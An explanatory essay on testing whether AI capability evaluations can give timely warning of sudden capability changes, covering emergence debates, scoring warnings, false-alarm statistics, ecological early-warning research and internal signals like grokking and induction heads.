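# Testing whether AI evaluations can warn of a coming change in capability

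## Capability breaks and what it means to test a test

An AI evaluation is any procedure that assigns a result to the behaviour of an AI system, from a list of exam questions to a programming job that takes hours in a controlled environment. Developers use evaluations to decide whether a model needs stronger safeguards before release. Regulators have begun to use them too, for example to help determine which general-purpose models count as posing systemic risk under the European Union's AI Act. The results describe the model that was tested, but readers usually want to know about the next model as well, because preparing for a dangerous or disruptive ability takes time.

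A capability break is a change in what AI systems can do that departs from the earlier pattern, such as a sudden rise in ability or a lasting change in the pace of progress. Meta-evaluation means testing an evaluation method itself, in this case to see whether it can warn of a break before it happens. Most of the evidence on whether evaluations can do this comes from small models, simulations and preprints that no journal has reviewed.

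### What testers run

Most evaluations start from a benchmark. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), a review of about 110 critical studies, defines a benchmark as test data combined with a metric, which researchers take to represent some task or ability and use to compare models. MMLU, for example, is a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 topics, including law, history and mathematics. Its metric is the share of right answers, and random guessing earns about 25%.

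In an agent task, the model gets a goal and some tools, such as a command line, and takes many actions before anyone grades the outcome. In the slides for his course on training language models, Nathan Lambert describes measurement at the frontier as running hours-long expert tasks many times. Because the model can execute commands, testers confine it to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. The software that supplies the model's prompts, tools and memory and records the result is called the harness.

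Elicitation is everything testers do to bring out a model's capabilities, including wording the prompt, providing tools, training the model further, and allowing more computing time per question. A score therefore depends partly on the testers' effort, and a low score may reflect weak effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that performance depends heavily on the prompt and the test examples, which makes it hard to prove with high confidence that a system cannot perform a dangerous task.

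### Measuring well and predicting well

Testers judge a test partly by its construct validity, a term from psychology for the degree to which a test measures what its name claims. Eriksson and colleagues describe an image classifier that seemed to diagnose collapsed lungs from X-rays with high accuracy. It had learned to spot the chest drain that doctors insert to treat the condition, and when researchers removed the images with drains, performance fell by more than 20%. They also describe a test of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, on problems from the programming site Codeforces. The model regularly solved easy problems added before 5 September 2021 but none added later, which suggests that it relied more on memory than on skill.

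Predictive validity is how well a result forecasts something else, at another time or in another place. Sailors used barometers, which measure only air pressure, to foresee storms. A thermometer measures temperature very well but is a poor guide to next week's weather. AI tests can also have one kind of validity without the other. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) reports that structural and predictive tests of validity disagree about economic benchmarks for frontier models. *Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025) argues that evaluators treat scores as measurements of capability without specifying what "capability" means. This may be part of the problem, because without a definition it is unclear what a score on today's model should imply about its successor.

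The simplest reason a benchmark may fail to measure the next model is that its tasks are too easy. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) points out that a single benchmark covers a limited range of difficulty and can miss even large differences between models outside that range. A benchmark is saturated when models score near its maximum. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) lists five popular benchmarks for which the original makers or others released successors within two years, including SWE-Bench for software engineering and the puzzle set ARC-AGI.

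A harder problem arises when the new model works differently, and there is some direct evidence on this. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), a preprint, describes a way to try to get more information from saturated tests by examining how a model solved each item. The researchers grouped past models by half-year of release. For each half-year, they took the questions that the previous period's three best models had all answered correctly, and gave their estimation methods only correct solutions to those questions. The methods then had to estimate how well each new model would do on the harder questions. The best method used a language model as a judge to compare pairs of solutions. Over 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026, its prediction error was about one-fifth that of a baseline that gave every new model the average ability of its predecessors.

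The researchers then ran the same procedure on earlier periods. Judges calibrated on the models of late 2024 underestimated the first reasoning models of early 2025, which write out long chains of working before they answer. Across mathematics and science, the judging method failed to beat the crude baseline in four of ten periods, so the arrival of reasoning models was not the only time it did poorly. The task was also easier than warning of such a model before its release, because the judges could see the new model's own solutions.

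### Wang's argument

Lun Wang generalised the worry in an essay of 17 May 2026, "Your Evals Will Break and You Won't See It Coming". Wang argues that evaluators assume the next model will be a stronger version of the current one. Harder questions of the same type will do if that is true, but if the next model differs in kind, the old test may keep producing plausible scores that no longer measure what they used to. Wang says the field lacks "order parameters" for such changes and should build tests that detect when they have become obsolete.

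The term comes from physics. Above about 770 °C, a piece of iron has no magnetisation of its own because its atomic magnets point in all directions. As the iron cools below that temperature, they line up and the magnetisation rises from zero. Temperature is the control variable, the quantity the experimenter changes. Magnetisation is the order parameter, the single quantity that shows which state the iron is in. For a language model, the control variable could be the amount of computation in training or the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network). Nobody has a general counterpart of magnetisation, although researchers have found quantities that track hidden progress in small networks on particular tasks.

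Wang's essay is an argument and doesn't report any trial of a test that can detect when it has become obsolete. Evidence for the diagnosis has to come from elsewhere, such as the failure of the judges on the first reasoning models. The analogy also supports less than it first seems to. An order parameter stays at zero until the transition begins, so it identifies the new state only once the system enters it. To predict the change, a physicist needs other information, such as the critical temperature or the growing fluctuations near it.

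It is also unclear whether jumps in benchmark scores resemble phase transitions at all. In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), who specialise in complex systems, object to how AI researchers use the word "emergence". In their view, a steep rise in accuracy is not enough, and researchers would have to show that the network has reorganised internally in a way that permits a new and simpler description. If they are right, the search for order parameters has to begin inside the model, because score curves alone will not supply them.

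A month before Wang, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) similarly argued that saturation, leaked test questions and the pressure to optimise for scores will undermine any static evaluation. It proposes a standing institutional capacity to refresh assessments faster than anyone can game them. This would help with those problems, but it would do less to address Wang's concern that the people writing the new questions will have the old kind of model in mind.

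### The dispute over sudden abilities

The question of whether abilities arrive without warning goes back to *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022). They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted it. Krakauer and colleagues cite scores on three-digit addition of 1% for a model with 6 billion parameters, 8% for one with 13 billion and 80% for one with 175 billion. Wei and colleagues gathered dozens of such cases.

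One example is the Word in Context benchmark, which tests whether a model grasps the meaning of a word in its sentence. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, did no better than chance at any size. Its developers suggested that the architecture or the training objective might be to blame, and proposed a different design. Google's PaLM kept the same general design and later rose above chance at 540 billion parameters, so a larger model was enough to get past what had looked like a limit of the method.

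Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, traced many of the jumps to researchers' choice of metric. Suppose the probability *p* that a model gets a single token (a digit or a piece of a word) right rises smoothly with model size. If a metric gives credit only when all *L* tokens of the answer are correct, and if errors are independent, accuracy is roughly *p* to the power *L*, which stays near zero over a wide range of model sizes and then rises sharply. A metric that counts wrong tokens gives roughly *L*(1 − *p*), which falls in proportion to the per-token error rate and shows no jump.

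They checked this on the GPT-3 family with multiplication and addition problems. When they kept the models' answers fixed and changed only the metric, the jump became a steady slope. With a larger set of test questions, even the small models scored above chance on strict accuracy. In BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two metrics, both all-or-nothing. The team also made an ability seem to appear suddenly in simple image networks by choosing a strict enough cut-off.

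An agent task works the same way, with steps in place of tokens. Take a job of ten steps, all of which must succeed:

| Success at each step | Success at the whole task | Average attempts per completed task |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.006 | 165 |
| 0.80 | 0.11 | 9.3 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 | 2.9 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 1.7 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 1.1 |

Between the second row and the fourth, success per step rises by less than a fifth, while success at the whole task rises more than fivefold. A weaker model, with a 0.60 chance of success per step, has about a 75% chance of completing none of 50 such tasks, and would then get the same score as a model with no ability. These figures assume that the steps are independent and that the model never repairs a mistake. Real agents sometimes repair mistakes, and sometimes misread the instructions at the start and fail every step, so actual curves will differ.

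The jump matters even though the curve is smooth. Someone who needs a payroll run finished or a software fault repaired gets little from nine correct steps out of ten. The person may as well do the job if the model needs nine attempts per success, but handing it over makes sense if the model needs fewer than two and the result is easy to check. Completion matters in the same way for a harmful task that achieves its aim only when finished. A forecaster should therefore record success on individual steps, while a user's risk assessment should depend on success on the whole task. In cases like this one, a warning is possible in principle because the step success rate changes long before the completion rate does.

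Wei and colleagues had already warned that exact-match scoring can hide gradual gains. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they showed that a finer measure improved in small models while accuracy stayed flat, but they added that this measure did not let them predict the scale at which accuracy would jump. Schaeffer and colleagues stated that nothing in their paper should be read as claiming that large language models cannot have emergent abilities.

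Later work has found jumps that persist when the metric changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) plots results on two exam benchmarks, MMLU and C-Eval, against pre-training loss, which is the model's average error in predicting text. Accuracy began to improve only after the loss fell below a threshold, and so did two continuous measures, including the probability the model assigned to the right answer.

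Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) found in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* that chance plays a large part in whether a model gains a capability. They trained hundreds of small models on addition. Models of the same size differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the data. The runs fell into two clusters, one that could handle numbers longer than those in training and one that could not. As model size increased, the share of successful runs rose gradually, but the most common outcome switched abruptly from failure to success. The clusters remained when the team replaced accuracy with a continuous measure of error.

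To test something closer to a real language model, the researchers re-randomised the top layer of Qwen2.5, a family of open models, 80 times and continued training each time on a mixture with 10% MMLU questions. At half a billion parameters, the runs again split into clusters. This result is limited evidence because the runs in the failing cluster mainly hadn't learned the answer format.

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined the inner workings of the Pythia models, which come with copies saved throughout training. They used five sizes between 14 and 410 million parameters, with ten seeds each. On a task of continuing a repeated sequence, every run at the two largest sizes succeeded, some smaller ones never did, and the timing of success varied by seed. The probability of the right answer jumped between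 one saved copy and the next, just as the model formed certain attention patterns, which determine which earlier tokens it draws on. When the researchers transplanted these patterns into the copy from just before the jump, most of the ability appeared early. The models are tiny by current standards and each test used a single example, though the researchers report that the findings hold with more.

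*Agentic Large Language Models*, a 2026 overview, still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested. The most reasonable reading is that some jumps come from the metric and others from training itself. When a jump comes from training, a forecast for a single run should be a probability, because two runs with the same recipe may differ in when or whether the ability appears.

### Four kinds of break

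The emergence debate is about jumps in level, where a score that had been rising slowly rises steeply from one model to the next. A change in the pace of progress can be harder to notice, because it takes several releases to establish and no single model may stand out. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* places many tests on one scale, and its forecast extrapolated from models available up to October 2024. Every model that advanced the frontier after that date was a reasoning model, a type that was rare in the earlier data. The paper also suggests that AI systems that contribute to AI research could speed up progress later.

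If no test covers an ability, there are no scores to extrapolate. Wei and colleagues observed that developers do not explicitly train a model for the tasks it can learn from a few examples in the prompt, and that the full range of these tasks is probably unknown. Adding benchmarks covers more abilities but not all of them, because someone has to think of an ability before writing a test for it.

The remaining kind of break can happen without a new model. Chain-of-thought prompting, which has the model write out intermediate steps before its final answer, raised existing models' scores on mathematical word problems. An evaluation from the month before the technique became known would have been accurate for the prompts then in use but would have underestimated what users could soon get from the same model. Trials on smaller models would not have helped, because in the results that Wei and colleagues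 collected, the technique beat ordinary prompting only above roughly 10²³ training operations, or about 100 billion parameters. Small-model trials would also have wrongly suggested that training models to follow written instructions harms performance, because it did so at 8 billion parameters and below but improved performance at around 100 billion.

A successful warning of a jump in level might be a change in the step rate, or in some quantity inside the network, while the headline score is still flat. A warning of a change of pace would have to come early enough in the new trend to be useful. A method could be good at detecting one and useless for the other. Almost any curve also contains a wiggle before the moment that matters that someone can call a signal once the outcome is known. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026), a preprint on training runs, applies a stricter standard,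 with forecasts issued in advance, a blind trial and 18 runs in which the researchers had deliberately blocked the ability, to see whether the method raised a false alarm. Few evaluations of frontier models have been tested in a comparable way.

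## How to score a warning

To score a warning, testers first define the event, the moment at which they count an ability as present. Two people should be able to apply the criterion in the same way, for example "the model completes at least half of these 50 tasks in two consecutive tests". Even a precise rule can misdate the event. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, the preprint with the deliberately blocked runs, at first dated the event to the point where a run reached half of its own highest score. A single abnormally high reading late in training can raise that maximum and move the date. After this kind of rule failed twice, the author switched to an absolute threshold.

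A warning also needs an expiry date. Anyone who announces that progress will speed up, without saying by when, can simply wait until it does. Given an event and a period, there are four outcomes to count, plus the correct silence when neither an alarm nor an event occurs:

| Outcome | What happened |
|---|---|
| Timely warning | The alarm came before the event and left enough time to prepare |
| Late warning | The alarm came before the event but left too little time |
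| Miss | The event came with no alarm before it |
| False alarm | The alarm came and no event followed within the period |

Whether a warning is timely depends on who receives it. Six weeks may be plenty of time to switch on a filter but far too little to hire a security team.

The lead time is the time between the alarm and the event. The false-alarm rate is the share of cases without a break in which the method gives an alarm. People can easily confuse this with the share of alarms that turn out wrong. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* (Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes, 2026), a review, reports that about 40% of the fish stocks flagged in one analysis did not later collapse, and calls this a false-positive rate. But that figure is the share of alarms that were wrong, and a fishery manager can't work out from it how many of the healthy stocks set off an alarm.

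### Why ranking skill is not enough

A high rank correlation between the time of a method's alarm and the time an ability appears does not show that the alarm came first. Rank correlation is 1 when two orders match exactly and near 0 when they are unrelated. Suppose a method gives an alarm in each of 30 training runs, and the runs with early alarms are also the ones in which the ability appears early. The correlation will be high even if the method only detects the ability as it appears.

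*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* compares two alarms on 30 small language models that differed only in their random seed. One alarm went off when a certain internal component had formed, and the other when the training loss fell below a threshold chosen in hindsight to suit that alarm. Both had a rank correlation of 0.977 with the event. The first had a median lead of 975 steps, or about 15% of training, while the second had a median lead of 50 steps and in at least one run came after the event. The author had registered rank correlation as the only measure for this comparison and later called that choice a mistake.

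Lead time alone is also a poor score, because an alarm that goes off at the first step of every run has the longest possible lead time but carries no information. Testers therefore need to report ranking skill, lead time and the false-alarm rate together.

A forecast of timing should also come with a range. If a method gives 90% intervals, about 90% of events should fall inside them, and the share that does is the interval coverage. Width matters too, because any method can reach full coverage with wide enough intervals. Split conformal prediction is one way to build the intervals. It measures the forecast errors on past cases that were set aside, then makes the interval wide enough to have contained 90% of those errors. This works only if new cases resemble the ones set aside. In the preprint, intervals about 300 steps wide, calibrated on 15 runs, contained the event in all of the other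 15 runs. Intervals built the same way on the loss alarm also had good coverage, but gave only 50 steps of notice.

### How often an alarm is right

Most of a detector's alarms can be false even if it rarely misses a break. Suppose a break has a 10% chance of happening in any given period and the detector catches 90% of breaks. The table compares two false-alarm rates over 1,000 periods under these assumptions. The higher rate, 38%, is the average that *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* reports for its detector on simulated data with no acceleration.

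| | 38% false-alarm rate | 5% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Periods with a break | 100 | 100 |
| Correct alarms | 90 | 90 |
| False alarms | 342 | 45 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 21% | 67% |
| Chance of a break after silence | 1.8% | 1.2% |

With the noisier detector, an alarm raises the chance of a break from 10% to only 21%. Silence is more informative because it lowers the chance to below 2%, if the detector really catches 90% of breaks.

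A 21% chance may still be worth acting on. If preparation fully prevents the loss, it is worthwhile on average whenever the loss is more than about five times the cost of preparing. With the better detector, the loss only has to exceed 1.5 times that cost.

The result also depends heavily on how common breaks are, which nobody knows for AI. If they happen in 2% of periods instead of 10%, only 27% of alarms are correct, even for the detector with the 5% false-alarm rate. Scientists have the same problem when they test unlikely hypotheses. *The reproducibility of research and the misinterpretation of p-values* (2017) gives an example in which a positive result has a 26% risk of being false if the hypothesis had a 50% chance of being true before the test, and 76% if it had a 10% chance.

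### Why testers need many negative cases

Measuring a false-alarm rate requires negative cases, in which the tester knows that no break occurs. A training run that ended before the ability appeared does not quite qualify, because the ability might have appeared with more training and an alarm might have been right. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* separates such runs from runs in which the model learned the wrong structure, and from runs that the researcher designed so that the ability could not form. In the designed runs, the tester knows before training starts that no break will occur.

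The negatives should also include cases that look like a coming change in capability but aren't followed by one. A test that raises no false alarms on easy negatives may still raise them on these.

The number of cases limits what a clean record can prove. If the true false-alarm rate is *p* and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no false alarm in *n* cases is (1 − *p*) to the power *n*. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the value of *p* at which this chance has fallen to 5%:

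| Negative cases, all without a false alarm | Highest true rate compatible with the result |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 33 | 9% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

The preprint's 33 blocked runs without a false alarm are compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 9%. Supporting a claim of 5% or less takes 59 negative cases with no false alarms, or 93 with one. The preprint's minimum of five negative cases in each part of the data avoids the worst errors but is far too few to prove a low rate.

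Similar runs may provide even less evidence than the table suggests. Models that share an architecture and training data can all fail to trigger an alarm for the same reason, in which case 33 of them provide less information than 33 independent cases. The same arithmetic applies to successes, so even if all 15 of 15 events fall inside their intervals, the true coverage could be only 82%.

### How much lead time is enough

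A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. In this example, the horizon doubles every 4 months, and a developer wants safeguards in place before it reaches 32 hours. The developer tests the model every 3 months and needs 2 months to install the safeguards.

In the worst case, the horizon passes the alarm line the day after a test. Nobody notices for 3 months, and the safeguards then take another 2, so the alarm line has to be 5 months ahead of the danger line. Five months is 1.25 doublings, so the horizon grows by a factor of about 2.4 in that time. Dividing the danger line of 32 hours by 2.4 puts the alarm line at about 13.5 hours. By the time the next test detects the crossing, the horizon has reached about 23 hours.

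Now suppose that the developer sets the line at 13.5 hours and the doubling time then shortens:

| New doubling time | Time from 13.5 to 32 hours | Time left after the test, at worst | Alarm line needed for 5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months (no change) | 5 months | 2 months | 13.5 hours |
| 3 months | 3.75 months | 3 weeks | 10.1 hours |
| 2 months | 2.5 months | none | 5.7 hours |

In the last row, the horizon passes the danger line about two weeks before the test that should have given the warning. A fixed alarm line works least well when progress speeds up, which is one of the breaks it might have to detect. With a 3-month doubling time, testing more often, about every 7 weeks, would restore the 2 months needed for the safeguards.

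A shift of this size is plausible. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* cites an estimate that the doubling time may have fallen from 7 months to 4 in 2024. With a 7-month doubling time, the same calculation would have put the alarm at 19.5 hours. With a 4-month doubling time, an alarm at that level would have come less than 3 months before the danger line, which is less than the time between tests.

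The calculation also assumes that testers measure the horizon exactly and that it grows smoothly. If weak elicitation makes the horizon look half as long as it is, the developer loses another 4 months and needs an alarm at 6.7 hours. A single new model could also cross both lines at once, in which case no alarm line based on released models would help.

A lower alarm threshold gives earlier warnings but usually more false alarms. *Including trait-based early warning signals helps predict population collapse* (2016) measured this tradeoff in ecology. With the threshold at one standard deviation above normal, an alarm could come up to 16 days before the tipping point, but more than half of the signals were false positives. At two standard deviations, about 10% were false positives, and the method still detected as many as 65% of true cases. Developers face the same tradeoff when they set alert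 thresholds for their models.

### Fixing the rules in advance

Researchers who try many methods and publish the best one will usually have an impressive result. Gracia (2026), in *Sealed bets on emerging research topics*, measured part of this effect on a system that picks medical research topics before they become popular. In a historical test, the system picked 20 topics for each of six years, or 120 in all. A pick counted as a success if yearly publications on the topic tripled within three years and reached 100. The best combination of methods chosen after seeing the scores had 88 successes, while the same procedure run blind had 82. The company that built the system produced this evidence and has not published the system's specification.

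Gracia's protocol fixes the date of the data, the list of candidates, the rule for success, and the comparison with chance before anyone can know the outcome. The choice of comparison affects how good the system looks. In the main historical test, the system had 85 successes. Random picks from all topics would have had 1.8, which makes the system look 47 times better than chance. Random picks from the system's own shortlist would have had 26.7, so the final selection was only about three times better than chance. A forecast that the next AI model will improve at programming should be scored against the stricter comparison, because most new models probably will improve at it.

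Registering a forecast in advance stops the forecaster from changing its terms later. Gracia publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of each list with an independent timestamp, which proves that the list existed on that date without revealing its contents. Someone could still register many forecasts and reveal only the ones that turned out right, so a registry should show how many were registered. Gracia also wrote down beforehand which result would mean that the historical success had been an artefact. The sealed lists come due in 2029 and 2030, and until then there is no evidence that the system can forecast the future. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* used a weaker form of registration, recorded in the author's own public code repository.

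Blind scoring applies the frozen method to new cases once, with no adjustment afterwards. If the event criterion leaves any room for judgement, the scorer should not know the forecast, because someone who expects a break in March may be more likely to find one then.

A back-test applies a method to past data, using only what was known at each date. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* reports one that extrapolated from data ending just before the first reasoning models. It only slightly underestimated the next year's progress, even though the researchers had deliberately chosen a date that made prediction difficult. Back-tests are easy to run and can quickly expose a bad method, but success in one is weaker evidence because the person who designed the method usually knows what happened next.

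The data may also contain information from after the date being tested, because database maintainers add late records and correct old ones. When Gracia reran an unchanged program for the same past date on an updated database, it picked the same 20 topics, but eight of them changed rank. AI benchmark scores can also change when testers rerun an old model with a better harness, so a fair back-test needs a copy of the scores saved at the time.

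### What ecologists learned

Ecologists have been trying since the 2000s to predict the collapse of fisheries, lakes and coral reefs. Their main method relies on what physicists call critical slowing down. A ball in a deep bowl rolls back quickly after a push. As the bowl flattens, the ball takes longer to return, and repeated pushes carry it further from the centre. An ecosystem near a tipping point should also recover more slowly from disturbances. Measurements of it should spread out more (rising variance), and each should resemble the previous one more closely (rising autocorrelation).

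In *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions*, Boettiger and Hastings (2012) tested how reliable these signs are, using records from a simulated population under growing pressure, a laboratory population of water fleas that experimenters were driving towards a crash, and an Antarctic ice core covering a past glaciation. They fitted two models to each record, one of a stable system and one of a system approaching a tipping point. They then generated 500 artificial records from each model and checked how well rising variance told the two groups apart. They compared this with a likelihood method, which is based on how much better one model fits a record than the other.

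| Record | Crashes caught at 5% false alarms: variance | Crashes caught at 5% false alarms: likelihood | False alarms when catching 90%: variance | False alarms when catching 90%: likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated population | 25% | 61% | 49% | 55% |
| Water fleas | 5.0% | 34% | 81% | 35% |
| Ice core | 5.4% | 100% | 93% | 0% |

An alarm that went off at random 5% of the time would also catch 5% of crashes, so rising variance was almost useless on two of the three records. The likelihood method mostly did better, but its results are a best case because the artificial records came from the same equations it fits. Each pair of numbers is one point on a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots the share of crashes caught against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold. Boettiger and Hastings prefer these curves to the usual 5% significance test because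 it treats a false alarm as worse than a missed catastrophe.

A second problem comes from the choice of cases. *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (Boettiger and Hastings, 2012) describes a California trial in which a mathematics instructor testified that fewer than one person in 12 million would match the culprit's description. The court convicted a man who matched it, but in a city of millions, several people might match. The instructor had estimated the chance that an innocent person would fit the evidence, which is different from the chance that a person who fits it is innocent. The state's Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 1968.

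The two ecologists argue that researchers make a similar mistake when they study only systems known to have collapsed. They simulated populations under constant conditions, with nothing pushing them towards a tipping point. In 266 of the simulations, the population died out by chance. The ecologists cut off each of these records just before the collapse, but many still showed a stronger rise in variance and autocorrelation than the simulations as a whole. To cross the threshold against the pull of a stable state, a population needs a rapid run of bad luck, and the resulting steps in the same direction look like the warning sign.

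Another ecologist, J. M. Drake, suggested that this pattern might help forecast collapses caused by chance. Boettiger and Hastings (2013), in *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions*, replied that the pattern appears before any large chance swing, whether or not a collapse follows. They found it even in a model with only one stable state, where no collapse is possible.

Collecting famous jumps in AI ability and looking for what came just before them carries the same risk. Chance also affects whether small language models gain some abilities, as Zhao and colleagues found with addition. Boettiger and Hastings recommend repeating the experiment many times and keeping every run, including those in which nothing happened. Repeating training is practical for small models but hardly for a frontier model that a developer trains once.

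Researchers in other fields have found more sources of false alarms. Jäger and Füllsack (2019), in *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis*, identify classes of systems that always show the warning signs but never have a critical transition. *Examining the research methods of early warning signals in clinical psychology* (2025) points out that a transition itself raises variance and autocorrelation, so a researcher whose measuring window includes part of the transition can mistake that rise for an advance warning. Removing the gradual trend from the data does not fully solve this.

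In *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023) tested warning indicators on plankton records from nine lakes, using 44 series with a critical transition and 242 without one. Most of the indicators did no better than chance, even though the team had chosen the data processing that gave the best results on the lakes with transitions. One version of a machine-learning detector recognised 92% of the transitions in monthly data, so it would have looked excellent if tested only on lakes with transitions. But it also raised false alarms in 80% of the series without one. At those rates, about 17% of its alarms would be right in a collection where 15% of the series have a transition.

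Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes conclude that most of the evidence in ecology is still retrospective. They found no marine study in which researchers set thresholds beforehand, managers made decisions, and someone then checked the predictions against what happened. They describe the same gap for the other ecosystems they reviewed, and call for researchers to measure false-alarm rates and lead times under realistic conditions.

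The more encouraging results in their review come from fields with many comparable cases. A model trained on more than 54,000 intensive-care admissions gave early warning of 90% of circulatory failures, with far fewer false alarms than monitors that use simple thresholds. It performed worse when researchers applied it to patients from elsewhere without recalibrating it.

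## Warning signs inside a training run

Small neural networks take so little compute to train that researchers can build dozens of negative cases and look inside each network while it learns. If some internal part has to be in place before the model can do a task, the appearance of that part could serve as a warning. Most work on this idea uses two cases of sudden learning, grokking and the formation of induction heads.

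### Grokking

Grokking is a long delay between when a network memorises its training examples and when it can solve new ones. The standard example is addition on a dial with 113 positions, where 50 + 80 gives 17 because the count starts again after 112. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer (a tiny version of the network behind language models) on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest. The network soon answered every training example correctly but still did badly on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, or epochs, its accuracy on unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%.

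The team then worked out how the finished network adds. It turns each number into an angle and adds the angles, much as a person might turn a dial by 50 positions and then by 80. To choose an answer to *a* + *b*, it scores each candidate *c* with a weighted sum of five waves of the form

cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113)

with a different whole number *k* in each. Every wave is at its maximum when *c* is the right answer. With a single *k*, some wrong answers score almost as high, but they do worse on the other waves, so the right answer stands out in the sum. When the researchers removed any one of the five waves from the output, the network's error rose sharply. When they removed everything except the five, its error fell.

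Because they knew the method, they could measure the network's progress towards it. Their "excluded loss" is the network's error on the training examples after they delete the five waves from its output. Deleting the waves hardly changes the error of a network that has memorised the answers, but it raises the error of one that relies on the waves.

| Epochs | Error on unseen pairs | Excluded loss | What the network was doing |
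|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | High | Falls | Memorising |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | Still high | Rises | Building the addition circuit |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | Drops suddenly | Levels off | Discarding the memorised answers |

Training included weight decay, which steadily pushes the weights to be smaller. The circuit solves the problem with smaller weights than memorisation requires, so once the circuit is complete, weight decay removes the memorised solution. Without weight decay or something similar, the networks did not grok.

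The internal change therefore began about 8,000 epochs before the test results moved. Nanda and colleagues call such a quantity a progress measure, a term from theoretical work by Barak and colleagues (2022), and much of the later search for internal warning signs builds on their example. But they could not have used their measure as a warning during training, because they needed the finished network to know which five waves to delete. They also did not test it as a forecast by setting a fixed threshold and measuring the lead time and false-alarm rate, and they say they lack a general way to predict when the transition will happen.

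### Induction heads

The second case comes from language models. Transformers contain components called attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes a pair of heads that together continue a repeated pattern. Suppose the text reads "The cat sat on the mat. The cat". A previous-token head in an early layer attaches to each word a record of the word before it, so "sat" carries the record "cat". An induction head in a later layer then finds the word with the record "cat", which is "sat", and makes "sat" more likely as the next word. The rule works for any pair of tokens, including random ones the model has never seen together.

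A single-layer model cannot do this, because the induction head needs the output of the previous-token head. In models with two or more layers, the ability arrives abruptly. The team measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th, as a sign of how well it uses what it has already read. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) reports that, across 34 models, this advantage was below 0.15 nats before the change and about 0.4 nats after it, and that the change came after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. A nat is a unit of prediction error, and an advantage of 0.4 nats means the model gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability late in the text as early in it.

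Olsson and colleagues found that induction heads form at the same point in training as a jump in in-context learning. When they altered the architecture so that the heads formed at a different time, the jump moved too, and when they disabled the heads in small models, much of the ability disappeared. For large models, their evidence is mainly correlational. A detector for induction heads would give no warning, since the heads and the ability appear together. The previous-token head is a better candidate for a warning sign because it has to form first.

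### Other candidate signals

*Order parameters and phase transitions of continual learning in deep neural networks* (Shan, Li and Sompolinsky, 2024) comes closest in name to what Lun Wang asked for in the essay. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the final version in February 2026. The paper's order parameters measure how similar two tasks are, and its theory uses them to predict what happens when a network learns one task after the other.

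In one version, the tasks share a hidden layer but have separate output layers. The theory combines the tasks' inputs and rules into a similarity γ between −1 and 1. The network's behaviour depends on this similarity and on the load, which is the number of training examples per task divided by the network's width. The behaviour changes abruptly at a load of 1/γ². At loads between 1 and that boundary, the network remembers the first task perfectly but completely fails to generalise on the second. Above the boundary, it learns the second task and forgets part of the first. The boundary is at a load of 1.4 for a similarity of 0.84, and 3.7 for a similarity of 0.52. Experiments on image-labelling tasks matched the predicted boundary closely.

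This does predict an abrupt change, but it identifies the conditions under which a network will fail without predicting when in a training run the change will happen, so lead time doesn't apply. The experiments check where the boundary of those conditions lies but don't measure a false-alarm rate.

In *From density matrices to phase transitions in deep learning*, Hennick and Corlouer (2026) propose spectral indicators. One is a counterpart of heat capacity, which in physics can peak when a material changes state. According to *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, they applied their indicators in four settings but did not report lead times or false-alarm rates, or compare the indicators with simpler signals.

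*Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition in Neural Networks* (Ping Wang, 2026) measures how far a disturbance in one part of the training signal spreads through the network. The estimate crosses a critical value as the network learns, so it gives poor advance warning. It is closer to what physicists call an order parameter, a quantity that indicates which phase a system is in. It also requires comparing networks of eight sizes, so it can't be calculated from a single training run. The networks had between 81 and 2,001 parameters and learned a logical function with four possible inputs.

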